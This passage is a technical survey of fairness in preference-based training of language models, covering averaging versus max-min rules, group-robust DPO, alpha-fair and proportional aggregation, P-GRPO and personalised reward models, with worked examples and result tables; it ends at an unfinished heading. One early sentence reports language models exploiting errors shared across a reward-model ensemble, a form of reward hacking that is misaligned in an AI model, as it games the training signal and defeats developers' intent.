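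With a single reward model for everyone, the method can instead hold the model back too little. Ensemble members trained on the same pooled labels may all adopt the majority's taste and agree about answers the minority dislikes. Their variance is then low, so the method lets the model move freely against the minority's wishes. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models exploited mistakes that every member of an ensemble shared.

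Disagreement between people can also be mistaken for uncertainty. In six of their seven combinations, Banerjee and colleagues got their variances by asking a language model to represent a diverse population and give a wider range of scores where people would disagree. More feedback wouldn't reduce this kind of variance, so the trained model would stay near the reference model on contested questions however much the developer learned about what each side wanted. The reference model may already favour one side.

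### Collecting more feedback, or sharing it

The most direct remedy is to collect more comparisons from the groups with the least data. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. A representative sample isn't enough, since a group that makes up 2% of the population would still supply only 2% of the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes representation from diversity, which can mean giving a small group some influence even when its size alone would not justify including it. It also warns that a diverse set of annotators achieves little if the reward model averages away their differences.

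Some evidence suggests that better data reduces the need for restraint. SignCert-PO's advantage over plain GRPO was largest when the reward model had learned from 116,000 pairs, and narrowed as the number of pairs grew. Fresh data also helped. When Ono and colleagues periodically retrained the reward model on the language model's current answers, plain GRPO reached 57.6%, close to the 60.0% that SignCert-PO achieved without retraining. Combining SignCert-PO with retraining gave 62.3%. But the labels were simulated and came from one judge, which makes them much easier to get than comparisons from, say, speakers of a language with few annotators.

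The other reply is to let groups learn from one another. Mukherjee and colleagues write each group's reward parameters as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

B describes a few traits, such as a liking for brevity, and the method estimates B from everyone's comparisons. The vector w_u gives the weight that group u puts on each trait. A small group's data therefore only needs to determine a few weights, instead of a full reward model with perhaps thousands of parameters. The error bound depends on the size of the whole dataset. In experiments on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, this approach improved win rates by up to 20% over learning each group's reward separately.

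Pooling helps most when a group's tastes are an unusual mixture of common ones. A preference that no other group shares would need its own trait in B, which the method could learn only from that group's few comparisons. If B has no room for that trait, the method will fit the group to the nearest mixture of other people's tastes. The estimated uncertainty may then be low even though the reward is wrong, so a cautious training rule would not hold the model back.

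## Giving most weight to the worst-served group

Penalties that depend on uncertainty can keep the model's behavior close to the reference model for people who have given little feedback, even if the reference model serves them badly. Under an egalitarian rule, the developer identifies the group the model serves worst and gives that group's reward the most weight.

Supporters of rules that give most weight to the worst-served group object to averaging itself. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the training objective shouldn't systematically disadvantage any group, and that a single reward averaged over everyone disadvantages some groups even before the language model is trained on it. Its evidence covers only the reward model and comes from controlled data with a fixed set of clusters.

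*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) illustrates the objection to averaging with arithmetic. Suppose a change makes the model worse by some amount for a fraction ε of preferences and better by the same amount for the rest. The average changes by (1 − 2ε) times that amount, so averaging favours the change whenever ε is less than half, even if the model already served that fraction worst. In that case, the max-min rule, which chooses the model that makes the worst-served group as well off as possible, would reject the change.

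### What averaging does to a 20% minority

Suppose 80% of users want answer A to a prompt, 20% want answer B, and everyone always picks the answer they want. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.2. A wins 80% of the pooled comparisons, so its reward margin over B is ln 4, or 1.39. The trained model then gives A with probability σ(1.39/0.2), or 99.9%, so the minority's chance of getting its answer falls from one in two to about one in a thousand.

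Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, call this kind of loss an alignment gap. They score models by a group's own reward minus the usual KL penalty. The gap is the difference between the best score any model could achieve for the group and the score of the model trained on the pooled reward. They give a lower bound for group u:

$$\text{gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

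Here η_u is the group's share of the labels and ε measures how much its choices differ from other groups'. D limits the size of the reward model's features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from them, and L is one divided by the smallest probability the model gives to any answer. The bound is larger for groups with fewer labels and more unusual preferences.

The bound shrinks as β grows because a strong penalty keeps every model near the reference model, including the one that would suit the minority best. The table shows this for the 80–20 example, where the minority's reward is 1 for B and 0 for A.

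| β | B's share, pooled reward | B's share, minority's own reward | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 62% | 0.34 |
| 20 | 48% | 51% | 0.04 |

At β = 20 the gap almost disappears, but only because training hardly changes anything for anyone.

When β is large, the true gap falls roughly as 1/β, more slowly than the bound, because it equals β times the KL divergence between the two trained models, which falls as 1/β². The published proof uses 1 instead of β for the curvature of the objective and omits a square on ε(1 − η_u). Correcting these errors changes the size of the bound but not its direction.

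Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result shows only that one pooled reward cannot serve everyone well. When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, any single model serves at least one of them worse than a separate model for that group would.

### MaxMin-RLHF

The max-min rule needs a separate reward for each group, but preference data often don't include which group each person belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with a version of expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to the guesses. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices taken together. Each reward model is then trained on the choices of the people assigned to it, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. The method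 requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer must choose the number of groups in advance.

With a reward r_u for each group, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

At each step, the algorithm checks which group currently has the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update for that group alone.

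Every group faces the same β. Because the objective is concave in π, a standard minimax theorem gives the form of the solution:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_u q_u\, r_u(x,y)\Big)$$

The weights q_u add up to one and are positive only for the worst-off group, or groups if several tie. The max-min model is therefore an ordinary RLHF solution whose group weights depend on how well each group ends up.

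In the 80–20 example, suppose each group gets a reward of 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other. Both weights are then one half, the two rewards cancel, and the model stays at an even split. Moving towards either answer would make the group that prefers the other one worse off and would incur a KL penalty. So in a pure conflict, the max-min rule leaves an even reference model unchanged. Users get the answer they want 50% of the time, compared with 80% under averaging. The alignment gap goes from almost zero for the majority and 1.00 for the minority to 0.36 for both.

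This result doesn't depend on group sizes, so a minority of 1% would also get its answer half the time. The starting point affects how far the model has to move. A reference model that gave A 90% of the time would move 0.51 nats to reach the same even split.

The result also depends on the overall level of each group's rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 0.2 to both of the majority's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes the majority look better off, and the max-min model would then give A only 40% of the time. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model would remove this arbitrary constant, but it wouldn't show whether a gain of one point means the same to both groups.

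### Experiments with opposed preferences

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced very positive reviews that ignored the minority's preference for short ones, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences were easy to satisfy together.

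The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of more clearly opposed preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. In one pair, for example, one group wanted answers that a child in elementary school could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

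The next table shows how often GPT-4 chose each trained model's answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preference. In the last column, the first group is the majority.

| Preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, expert | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Concise, informative | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
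| Friendly, unfriendly | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the second group in every case without doing worse for the first. However, its reward models learned from 60 users split evenly between the groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 column, where most of the differences are under three points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Oddly, one model could beat the original on both friendliness and unfriendliness. Training may have improved the answers in ways that both groups liked.

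The rule also relies on learned rewards, which can be inaccurate for small groups. In another simulation by Mukherjee and colleagues, the minority wanted film reviews to be positive as well as concise. Its average score under MaxMin-RLHF was 0.59 when it supplied 1% of the data and 0.67 when it supplied 20%, compared with 0.81 when max-min training used the true rewards. They then tried learning shared traits from everyone's data, which helped at every group size in that task. On maths problems, this method raised the minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29 when the minority supplied 5% of the data. At 15%, it scored 0.28, while separate rewards scored 0.32.

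### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the max-min idea to DPO, so they don't need reward models. (Their method has the same initials as the GRPO described earlier but is unrelated to it.) They minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g)$$

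where D_g is group g's set of preference pairs. The algorithm treats this as a game between the model, which tries to lower a weighted sum of the losses, and an opponent, which chooses the group weights q_g to raise it. Each step draws a pair from the pooled data, computes its loss ℓ, and updates the weight of the group it came from:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

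The algorithm then rescales all the weights to add up to one, with η setting how fast they change. It multiplies the model's update on the pair by q_g N/N_g, where q_g is the weight of group g, N is the total number of pairs, and N_g is the number from that group. A group with a fifth of the data comes up a fifth of the time, but the factor N/N_g makes each of its pairs count five times as much, so its size doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

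The weights depend on accumulated losses. If one group's loss stays at 0.69 and another's at 0.40, with η at 0.01, the first group's weight grows from 50% to about 95% over 1,000 steps. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the models produced during training are averaged, the worst-group loss of the averaged model approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which it is if developers train only the model's last layer.

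Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method puts a group label in the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. If the 80–20 users had labels, the model could give A to one group and B to the other. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a model with unlimited flexibility, the max-min objective has the same ideal solution as ordinary training on labelled prompts. The group weights matter in practice because the groups share the model's parameters and some are harder to learn than others.

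To test this on real opinions, they used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They took 572 questions from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected, so people who chose other answers had no influence. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B with Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin on every pair.

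Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than the ordinary one, and smaller differences between countries. Training shifted weight to the second and fifth groups, which had the lowest accuracy at the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had more data than any other country, which would mean that the worst-served group need not be a minority.

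In simulations with 300 preference pairs, weighting each pair in inverse proportion to its group's size worked almost as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size. The robust method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In one variant, though, the robust version of Identity Preference Optimization overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-off group than the ordinary version did.

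Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective "might be overly conservative" and could reduce average performance. They suggest mixing it with an average, which amounts to replacing each group's weight with

$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\,q_g$$

where μ_g is a fixed weight and χ lies between 0 and 1. At χ = 0.5 and with five equally weighted groups, every group keeps at least 10% of the total weight, even if another is doing much worse. They leave open how to choose χ. They also say that the method offers little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally difficult to learn.

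### Losing some of the average

How much the max-min rule lowers the average depends on how much the groups disagree. In the 80–20 example, the share of users who get the answer they want falls by 30 percentage points. For the film reviews, the groups hardly conflicted, and one model could satisfy both. An egalitarian can accept a lower average for the sake of fairness, for reasons discussed later.

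A lower average is harder to defend if the worst-served group doesn't benefit. That group can fail to benefit because the rule uses only one group's reward at each step and discards what the model could have learned from the others. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared training on the average of the groups' rewards with training on the minimum. The models had to predict how different countries or American demographic groups would answer survey questions. On one of these tasks, two of the three models served the worst-off country no better with the minimum than with the average.

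### A group that nobody can satisfy

A group with weak or inconsistent preferences can receive all the training. In the earlier example of two groups with separate prompts, the preferred answer scored 1 for the wide-gap group and 0.25 for the narrow-gap group. The wide-gap group starts with an average reward of 0.5, while the narrow-gap group can never exceed 0.25. A max-min algorithm would therefore choose the narrow-gap group at every step and never train the model for the wide-gap group.

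Mukherjee and colleagues prove a more general version of this, in which the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over answers. The result requires at least that the groups' rewards share a zero point, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can make that group the worst off without changing its ideal model. They also find that identifying the worst-off group takes extra data. The amount their proof requires grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the difference in entropy between that group and the group with the next-highest entropy, so halving Δ multiplies the amount by 16.

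DPO losses avoid the arbitrary constant, but they still put the more consistent group at a disadvantage. Suppose one group agrees on its preferred answers 95% of the time and another only 60% of the time. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.693 on both groups. The best possible loss is 0.199 for the consistent group and 0.673 for the divided one. The max-min objective therefore can't improve further once the divided group's loss is 0.673 and the consistent group's loss is no higher. The model can meet the second condition by predicting the consistent group's preferences with only 52% confidence.

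One reply is to limit the influence of the most extreme data. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate worst-case training, and cites DORO, a 2021 method that discards the fraction of samples with the highest loss. This works well if those samples are mistakes, but in the divided group it would mostly discard samples from the 40% who prefer the other answer.

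A more direct reply is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss it could reach. The divided group would then stop attracting weight once the model had learned the little it could from that group's labels. But the lowest reachable loss is hard to estimate for a group with few labels.

### Who counts as a group

The 80–20 result assumes that the groups are the people who want A and the people who want B. Suppose the developer instead groups the same users by country, and that opinion splits 80–20 in every country. Each country's pooled reward favours A by the same margin, so every country is equally well served, and the max-min model gives A 99.9% of the time. The minority's share of answers falls from 50% to 0.1% because the developer drew the groups differently.

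Clustering people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids this problem. In the Tulu2-7B experiments, it put every user in the right group after four rounds. But there were only two kinds of user, with plainly opposed instructions, and the developers had set the number of clusters to two. With three kinds of user and two clusters, at least one cluster would have to combine people with different preferences.

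A max-min rule can't be applied using anonymous data alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers rules that combine the rewards of different types of user into one ranking of answers. Pooled preferences alone can determine that ranking only if the rule is affine, which essentially means a weighted average. A developer who wants to protect the worst off therefore needs some information about who made each choice.

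The approach of Brodkey and colleagues gives guarantees to every group on a list, and the groups can overlap, so a user could count as a member of a country, an age group and a profession at once. This makes any one way of dividing people less important, but someone still has to choose which groups to list.

### Between the average and the worst case

A developer can choose a point between the two extremes. One family of rules comes from research on sharing bandwidth in communication networks, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to teams of learning agents. Instead of adding up utilities x, these rules add up

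$$U_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ne 1\\[1.5ex] \ln x & \alpha = 1\end{cases}$$

At α = 0 this is ordinary averaging. As α grows, gains for the worse off count for more relative to gains for the better off, and in the limit only the worst off matter.

If each group's utility in the 80–20 example is the probability of getting its preferred answer, and there is no KL penalty, the best ratio of A to B is 4^(1/α). The table compares two of these rules with the earlier results.

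| Rule | A's share | Users who get their answer | Movement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 0.2 | 99.9% | 80% | 0.69 |
| α = 1 | 80% | 68% | 0.19 |
| α = 2 | 67% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Another family, which Srewa and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Park and others, combines the rewards r_1 to r_N of N groups into

$$\frac{1}{a}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a r_i}\Big)$$

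This value approaches the average group reward as a approaches zero, and the minimum as a becomes very negative. If two groups have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.60, and a = −5 gives 0.51.

Srewa and colleagues thought one fixed setting was too rigid. Their method, APPA, keeps a running average h_g of each group's reward and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, the lower-scoring group gets 73% of the weight. The training reward is roughly a weighted average, so every group's feedback contributes. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average.

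The following results are scores from 0 to 1, with the average over groups first and the worst-served group second.

| Task and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' answers, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Countries' answers, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Countries' answers, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
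| Countries' rankings, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| US groups' rankings, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |

APPA usually did best on both measures, and its largest gain over averaging for the worst-served group was 28%, in the fourth row. Only the last row shows the expected trade-off, in which the minimum rule helps the worst-served group most but lowers the average. In the first three rows, the worst-served country was within 0.03 of the average under every method, so there was little conflict to resolve. The models answered only multiple-choice questions, and the targets were another model's predictions of how each group would answer.

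*Which Preferences to Train On?* reaches the middle ground by limiting an imaginary adversary. The adversary chooses the distribution of preferences that makes the model look as bad as possible, but a cap stops it from putting all the weight on the worst preference. Raising the cap brings the rule closer to max-min.

A developer can also set a minimum for each group and maximise the overall result while meeting those minimums. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses this approach to choose whose preferences to collect. It allocates a fixed number of questions to maximise overall welfare, provided that each group's average utility reaches a set level. Once a group reaches that level, the developer no longer has to redirect effort to it, whereas the max-min rule keeps prioritising whichever group is worst off. If the minimum is too high, there may be no way to meet it for every group.

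These rules are still mostly research proposals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and several alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit, but calls some of the connections to social choice theory "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

### Answers in proportion to support

A proportional rule would give A 80% of the time in the 80–20 example, as the α = 1 rule does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, defend proportionality using the example of a near tie. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% the other, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the first, and so does Nash learning. A tiny change in opinion would make both methods switch to always giving the second, but it would barely change how often a proportional model gives each answer.

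The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. It limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, because 1% of people can never get their favourite chosen more than 1% of the time, whereas under the max-min rule they could get it chosen half the time.

Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry out a random dictatorship exactly, since populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. But win rates do limit how many people can favour each answer. Everyone whose favourite is A picks A in every comparison that includes it, so if A beats B 70% of the time and C 40% of the time, at most 40% of people can have A as their favourite. Kim and colleagues use these limits to work out which populations are possible, then choose a model that gives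 every favourite at least some fraction of its proportional share. Their method needs no group labels. It also has a setting that moves the model towards an answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one, but makes it less proportional.

Proportionality in this sense counts only first choices, so it can miss a good compromise. Suppose half of users value A at 1 and B at 0, the other half value them the opposite way, and everyone values a third answer, C, at 0.9. A strictly proportional model splits its answers between A and B and gives each group an average of 0.5. If the KL penalty is weak enough to let the model move to C, a model trained with either averaging or the max-min rule would answer C and give everyone 0.9.

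## Separate adaptation for each group or user

Averaging and the max-min rule give different results because everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same distribution of answers, so serving one group better can mean serving another worse. If the model is given information about who is asking, it can answer each group differently. Supporters of personalisation therefore see the need to ration changes to the model among groups as mostly a side effect of training one model on pooled preferences.

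*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment as adapting a model's outputs to an individual user. The formula for the ideal model stays the same, except that each group or user has a separate reward. In the 80–20 example, with β at 0.2, both groups could then get their preferred answer 99% of the time. The model would move 0.65 nats for each group, in opposite directions. A limit on the average KL would still make the groups share a single allowance of nats, but a developer whose adaptations are separate can limit the KL of each one.

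In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) calls separate adaptation a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. A developer can adapt a model to each user without keeping a full copy for each one, either by describing the user's preferences in the prompt or by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for that user. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

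But each adaptation needs evidence about what its user wants, and most users provide very little. Personalisation lets the model change more for each user, but is then limited largely by a lack of feedback.

### Personalized GRPO

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) describe a method from Apple that keeps one model but changes how training compares rewards. They observe that some preferences are harder to satisfy than others. For example, answers might typically score 0.8 for people who like brevity and 0.3 for people who want specialised technical detail. If training standardises both groups' rewards together, a good answer for the second group looks like a bad one.

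Their method, P-GRPO, compares each reward with the past rewards of the same group of users:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}$$

Here μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards that group u has received so far in training.

Suppose 80% of a batch comes from the first group and 20% from the second, and rewards within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1. The whole batch then has a mean reward of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The table shows the advantages of four answers to one prompt from the second group, with rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5.

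| Rewards compared with | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed batch | 0.7 | 0.22 | −1.79, −1.34, −1.34, −0.89 |
| The four answers (GRPO) | 0.4 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| The group's history (P-GRPO) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0, +1, +1, +2 |

Comparing the four answers with the mixed batch makes all of them less likely, including the best one. It also shrinks the difference between the best and worst answers to 0.89, because most of the batch's standard deviation comes from the gap between the two groups.

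Wang and colleagues relate their advantage to GRPO's with an identity, in which μ_x and σ_x are the mean and standard deviation for the answers to one prompt:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_u}\,\hat A_i + \frac{\mu_x-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}$$

In the example, the first factor is 0.71 and the second term is 1, so GRPO's +1.41 becomes +2.

The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and raising every possible answer equally would leave their probabilities unchanged. The term therefore doesn't change the average direction of training, apart from side effects of clipping and answer length, but it does affect how noisy the updates are.

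The first factor has a lasting effect. GRPO's division gives each prompt a hidden penalty proportional to its own σ_x, whereas P-GRPO gives all of a group's prompts a penalty proportional to σ_u. For small changes, the model's average movement for a group under P-GRPO is roughly f/(2β²), where f is the share of the group's reward variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. P-GRPO doesn't guarantee equal movement across groups, because a group that sends a mixture of easy and hard prompts has a lower f and the model moves less for it.

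The case against ordinary GRPO is also weaker than the mixed-batch example suggests. GRPO as DeepSeek defined it compares answers to a single prompt, so it doesn't mix users. Wang and colleagues give that definition in their equations, but their diagram of GRPO shows a batch mean that covers both groups. Their worked example, which uses right-or-wrong rewards, doesn't show a difference between GRPO and P-GRPO. For groups with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%, they calculate that GRPO's average signal is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and they say P-GRPO evens this out. But putting each group's mean and standard deviation into the P-GRPO formula gives the same three numbers.

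### Small gains on film choices

The main experiment used MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Given a user's profile and viewing history, the model had to pick the film the user watched next. Wang and colleagues sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, so people in the same cluster were not known to share tastes.

Qwen3-8B picked the correct film from four options 65.77% of the time after P-GRPO and 63.79% after GRPO. A table in the same paper gives 75.66% and 71.90% for the same model and dataset, with no explanation for the discrepancy. The gain is about two percentage points in the first set of figures and about four in the second. The next table uses the second set.

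| Training | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, 1 cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters, half of labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters, all labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

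A single cluster, in which every user shares the same running average, produced over a quarter of the gain in accuracy. Random cluster labels removed nearly all of the rest, so that part of the gain depended on meaningful clusters. With ten clusters, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell by only about one point. Gaps for different numbers of clusters aren't directly comparable, because small clusters produce more extreme averages even when the model treats everyone alike.

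Another method, which infers each user's preferences as a hidden variable, had almost the same accuracy (75.3%) but a gap of 23.2 points. Personalisation can therefore raise the average while making results less equal.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write book reviews and descriptions of music. Qwen3-8B's score for word overlap with a reference text rose from 0.608 to 0.614 for the reviews and from 0.434 to 0.465 for the music descriptions. AI judges preferred P-GRPO's reviews to GRPO's 67% to 75% of the time, but its music descriptions only 50% to 56% of the time. The groups in the review task were star ratings, which the prompt already stated, so this task provides little evidence about adapting to people. General knowledge scores changed by at most 0.6 points across the experiments.

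### Preference-Aware RLHF

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* proposes separating groups earlier, when the developer trains the reward model. Its method, Preference-Aware RLHF, sorts the feedback into clusters and fits one reward model to each.

The experiment used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. Twenty raters favoured answers of 20 to 35 words, twenty favoured 60 to 90 words, and twenty favoured formal, technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time. The next table shows how often the reward models predicted the choices of raters held out from training.

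| Group, as the paper labels it | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the "majority" went from best served to worst served. The "majority" had 20 raters, the same number as each "minority", so the experiment can't show that larger groups dominate smaller ones. The single reward model was also a weak baseline, doing slightly worse than chance overall.

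The fall in the gap could easily be chance. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, which leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group and a standard error of about five points on each group's accuracy. The 21-point rise in overall accuracy is much too large to be chance. So the experiment shows that when groups want incompatible things, separate reward models can predict their choices far better than one simple model can. It doesn't show how separate reward models would affect a language model's answers or how far it moves in training, because nobody trained a language model on these rewards.

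### Learning from other users

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies personal reward models that also learn from other users' data, much as Mukherjee and colleagues proposed for groups. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared traits, and the method has to learn both the traits and the weights.

Kang measures regret, the total reward that users lose because the model's top-ranked answer isn't their favourite. Kang's main theorem is that regret stays below a fixed limit, however long training continues, if users are diverse enough that their weights cover every combination of traits that could change somebody's best answer. Without such diversity, Kang shows that regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for a broad class of learning methods.

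The claim that diversity is necessary is weaker than it sounds, because Kang's other assumptions already guarantee diversity. Kang assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin, and that the set of possible reward functions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Any two reward functions that disagree about users' best answers must then differ by some minimum amount in the choices they predict, so enough data will always distinguish them. The lower bound therefore applies only to a case that these assumptions rule out. Kang's theorem about data collected in advance reaches its fast learning rate without assuming diversity.

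Diversity probably matters more for new users, whom the main theorems don't cover. Suppose all existing users care equally about brevity and warmth. Their choices show how much brevity and warmth an answer has in total, but not how much of each. A newcomer who wants brevity and dislikes warmth would gain little from their data. If some existing users cared only about brevity and others only about warmth, the method could learn the two traits separately. It would then need the newcomer's few comparisons only to estimate a weight for each trait.

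Kang simulated ten users with diverse preferences, and regret stopped growing early in a run of 400,000 rounds. Kang ran each of three settings once, always with diverse preferences, so the simulation doesn't test whether diversity caused regret to stop growing.

### Twenty comparisons per person

PRISM, a dataset of human preferences that researchers often use to test personalisation, has about 20 comparisons per person. Suppose someone prefers short answers but picks them only 60% of the time. There is a 13% chance that they would pick long answers in most of 20 comparisons, and a 32% chance that they would do so in most of five. A personal model trained on such a sample would shift toward long answers. Researchers call this shortage of data about new users the cold-start problem.

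Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, found that training on one person's data alone can be worse than not training. They trained an adapter for each PRISM user as a reward model on that user's comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method correctly predicted 54.8% of the user's other choices, compared with 57.2% when the user's history was put in the prompt instead.

The paper's own method, EXACT, scored 66.6%. It does not change the model's parameters and starts from a list of 42 attributes, such as "formal" and "concise". For each past comparison, it finds three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When the user sends a new prompt, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and reuses its attributes. The advantage was similar with two other base models, although each PRISM figure comes from only about 120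 test comparisons.

EXACT relies on similar prompts because one person's preferences can change with the topic. In one dataset, the same annotator chose numbered steps for a question about cooking lasagne and flowing prose for one about last-minute exam revision. Combining those choices into a single profile would lose both preferences.

Adding attributes to a prompt still changes the model's distribution of answers. No KL penalty limits this change, so a developer cannot use β to control how far prompt-based personalisation goes.

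More data doesn't always solve the problem. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two of the reward models tested got worse after adapting to 50 examples for each simulated user. Kang notes that the wider evidence is mixed, with some studies finding that ordinary models match or beat personalised ones.

Other methods use evidence beyond a user's own comparisons. *PerSPL* (2026) uses a few labelled comparisons to predict how the user would judge a large pool of unlabelled answers, then trains on those predictions. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses only the content in a user's history, without any comparisons. It roughly matched one strong personalised reward model on three datasets and scored slightly below another.

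Developers can also ask users more informative questions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, score answers on five qualities, including correctness and clarity, and skip comparisons that the user's earlier choices already settle. For example, if a user has repeatedly chosen accuracy over clarity, asking about that tradeoff again would reveal little. With the same number of questions, a Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 60.7%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary online DPO. The "users" in these experiments were AI models, and people are less willing to answer many questions.

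### Guessing the wrong group

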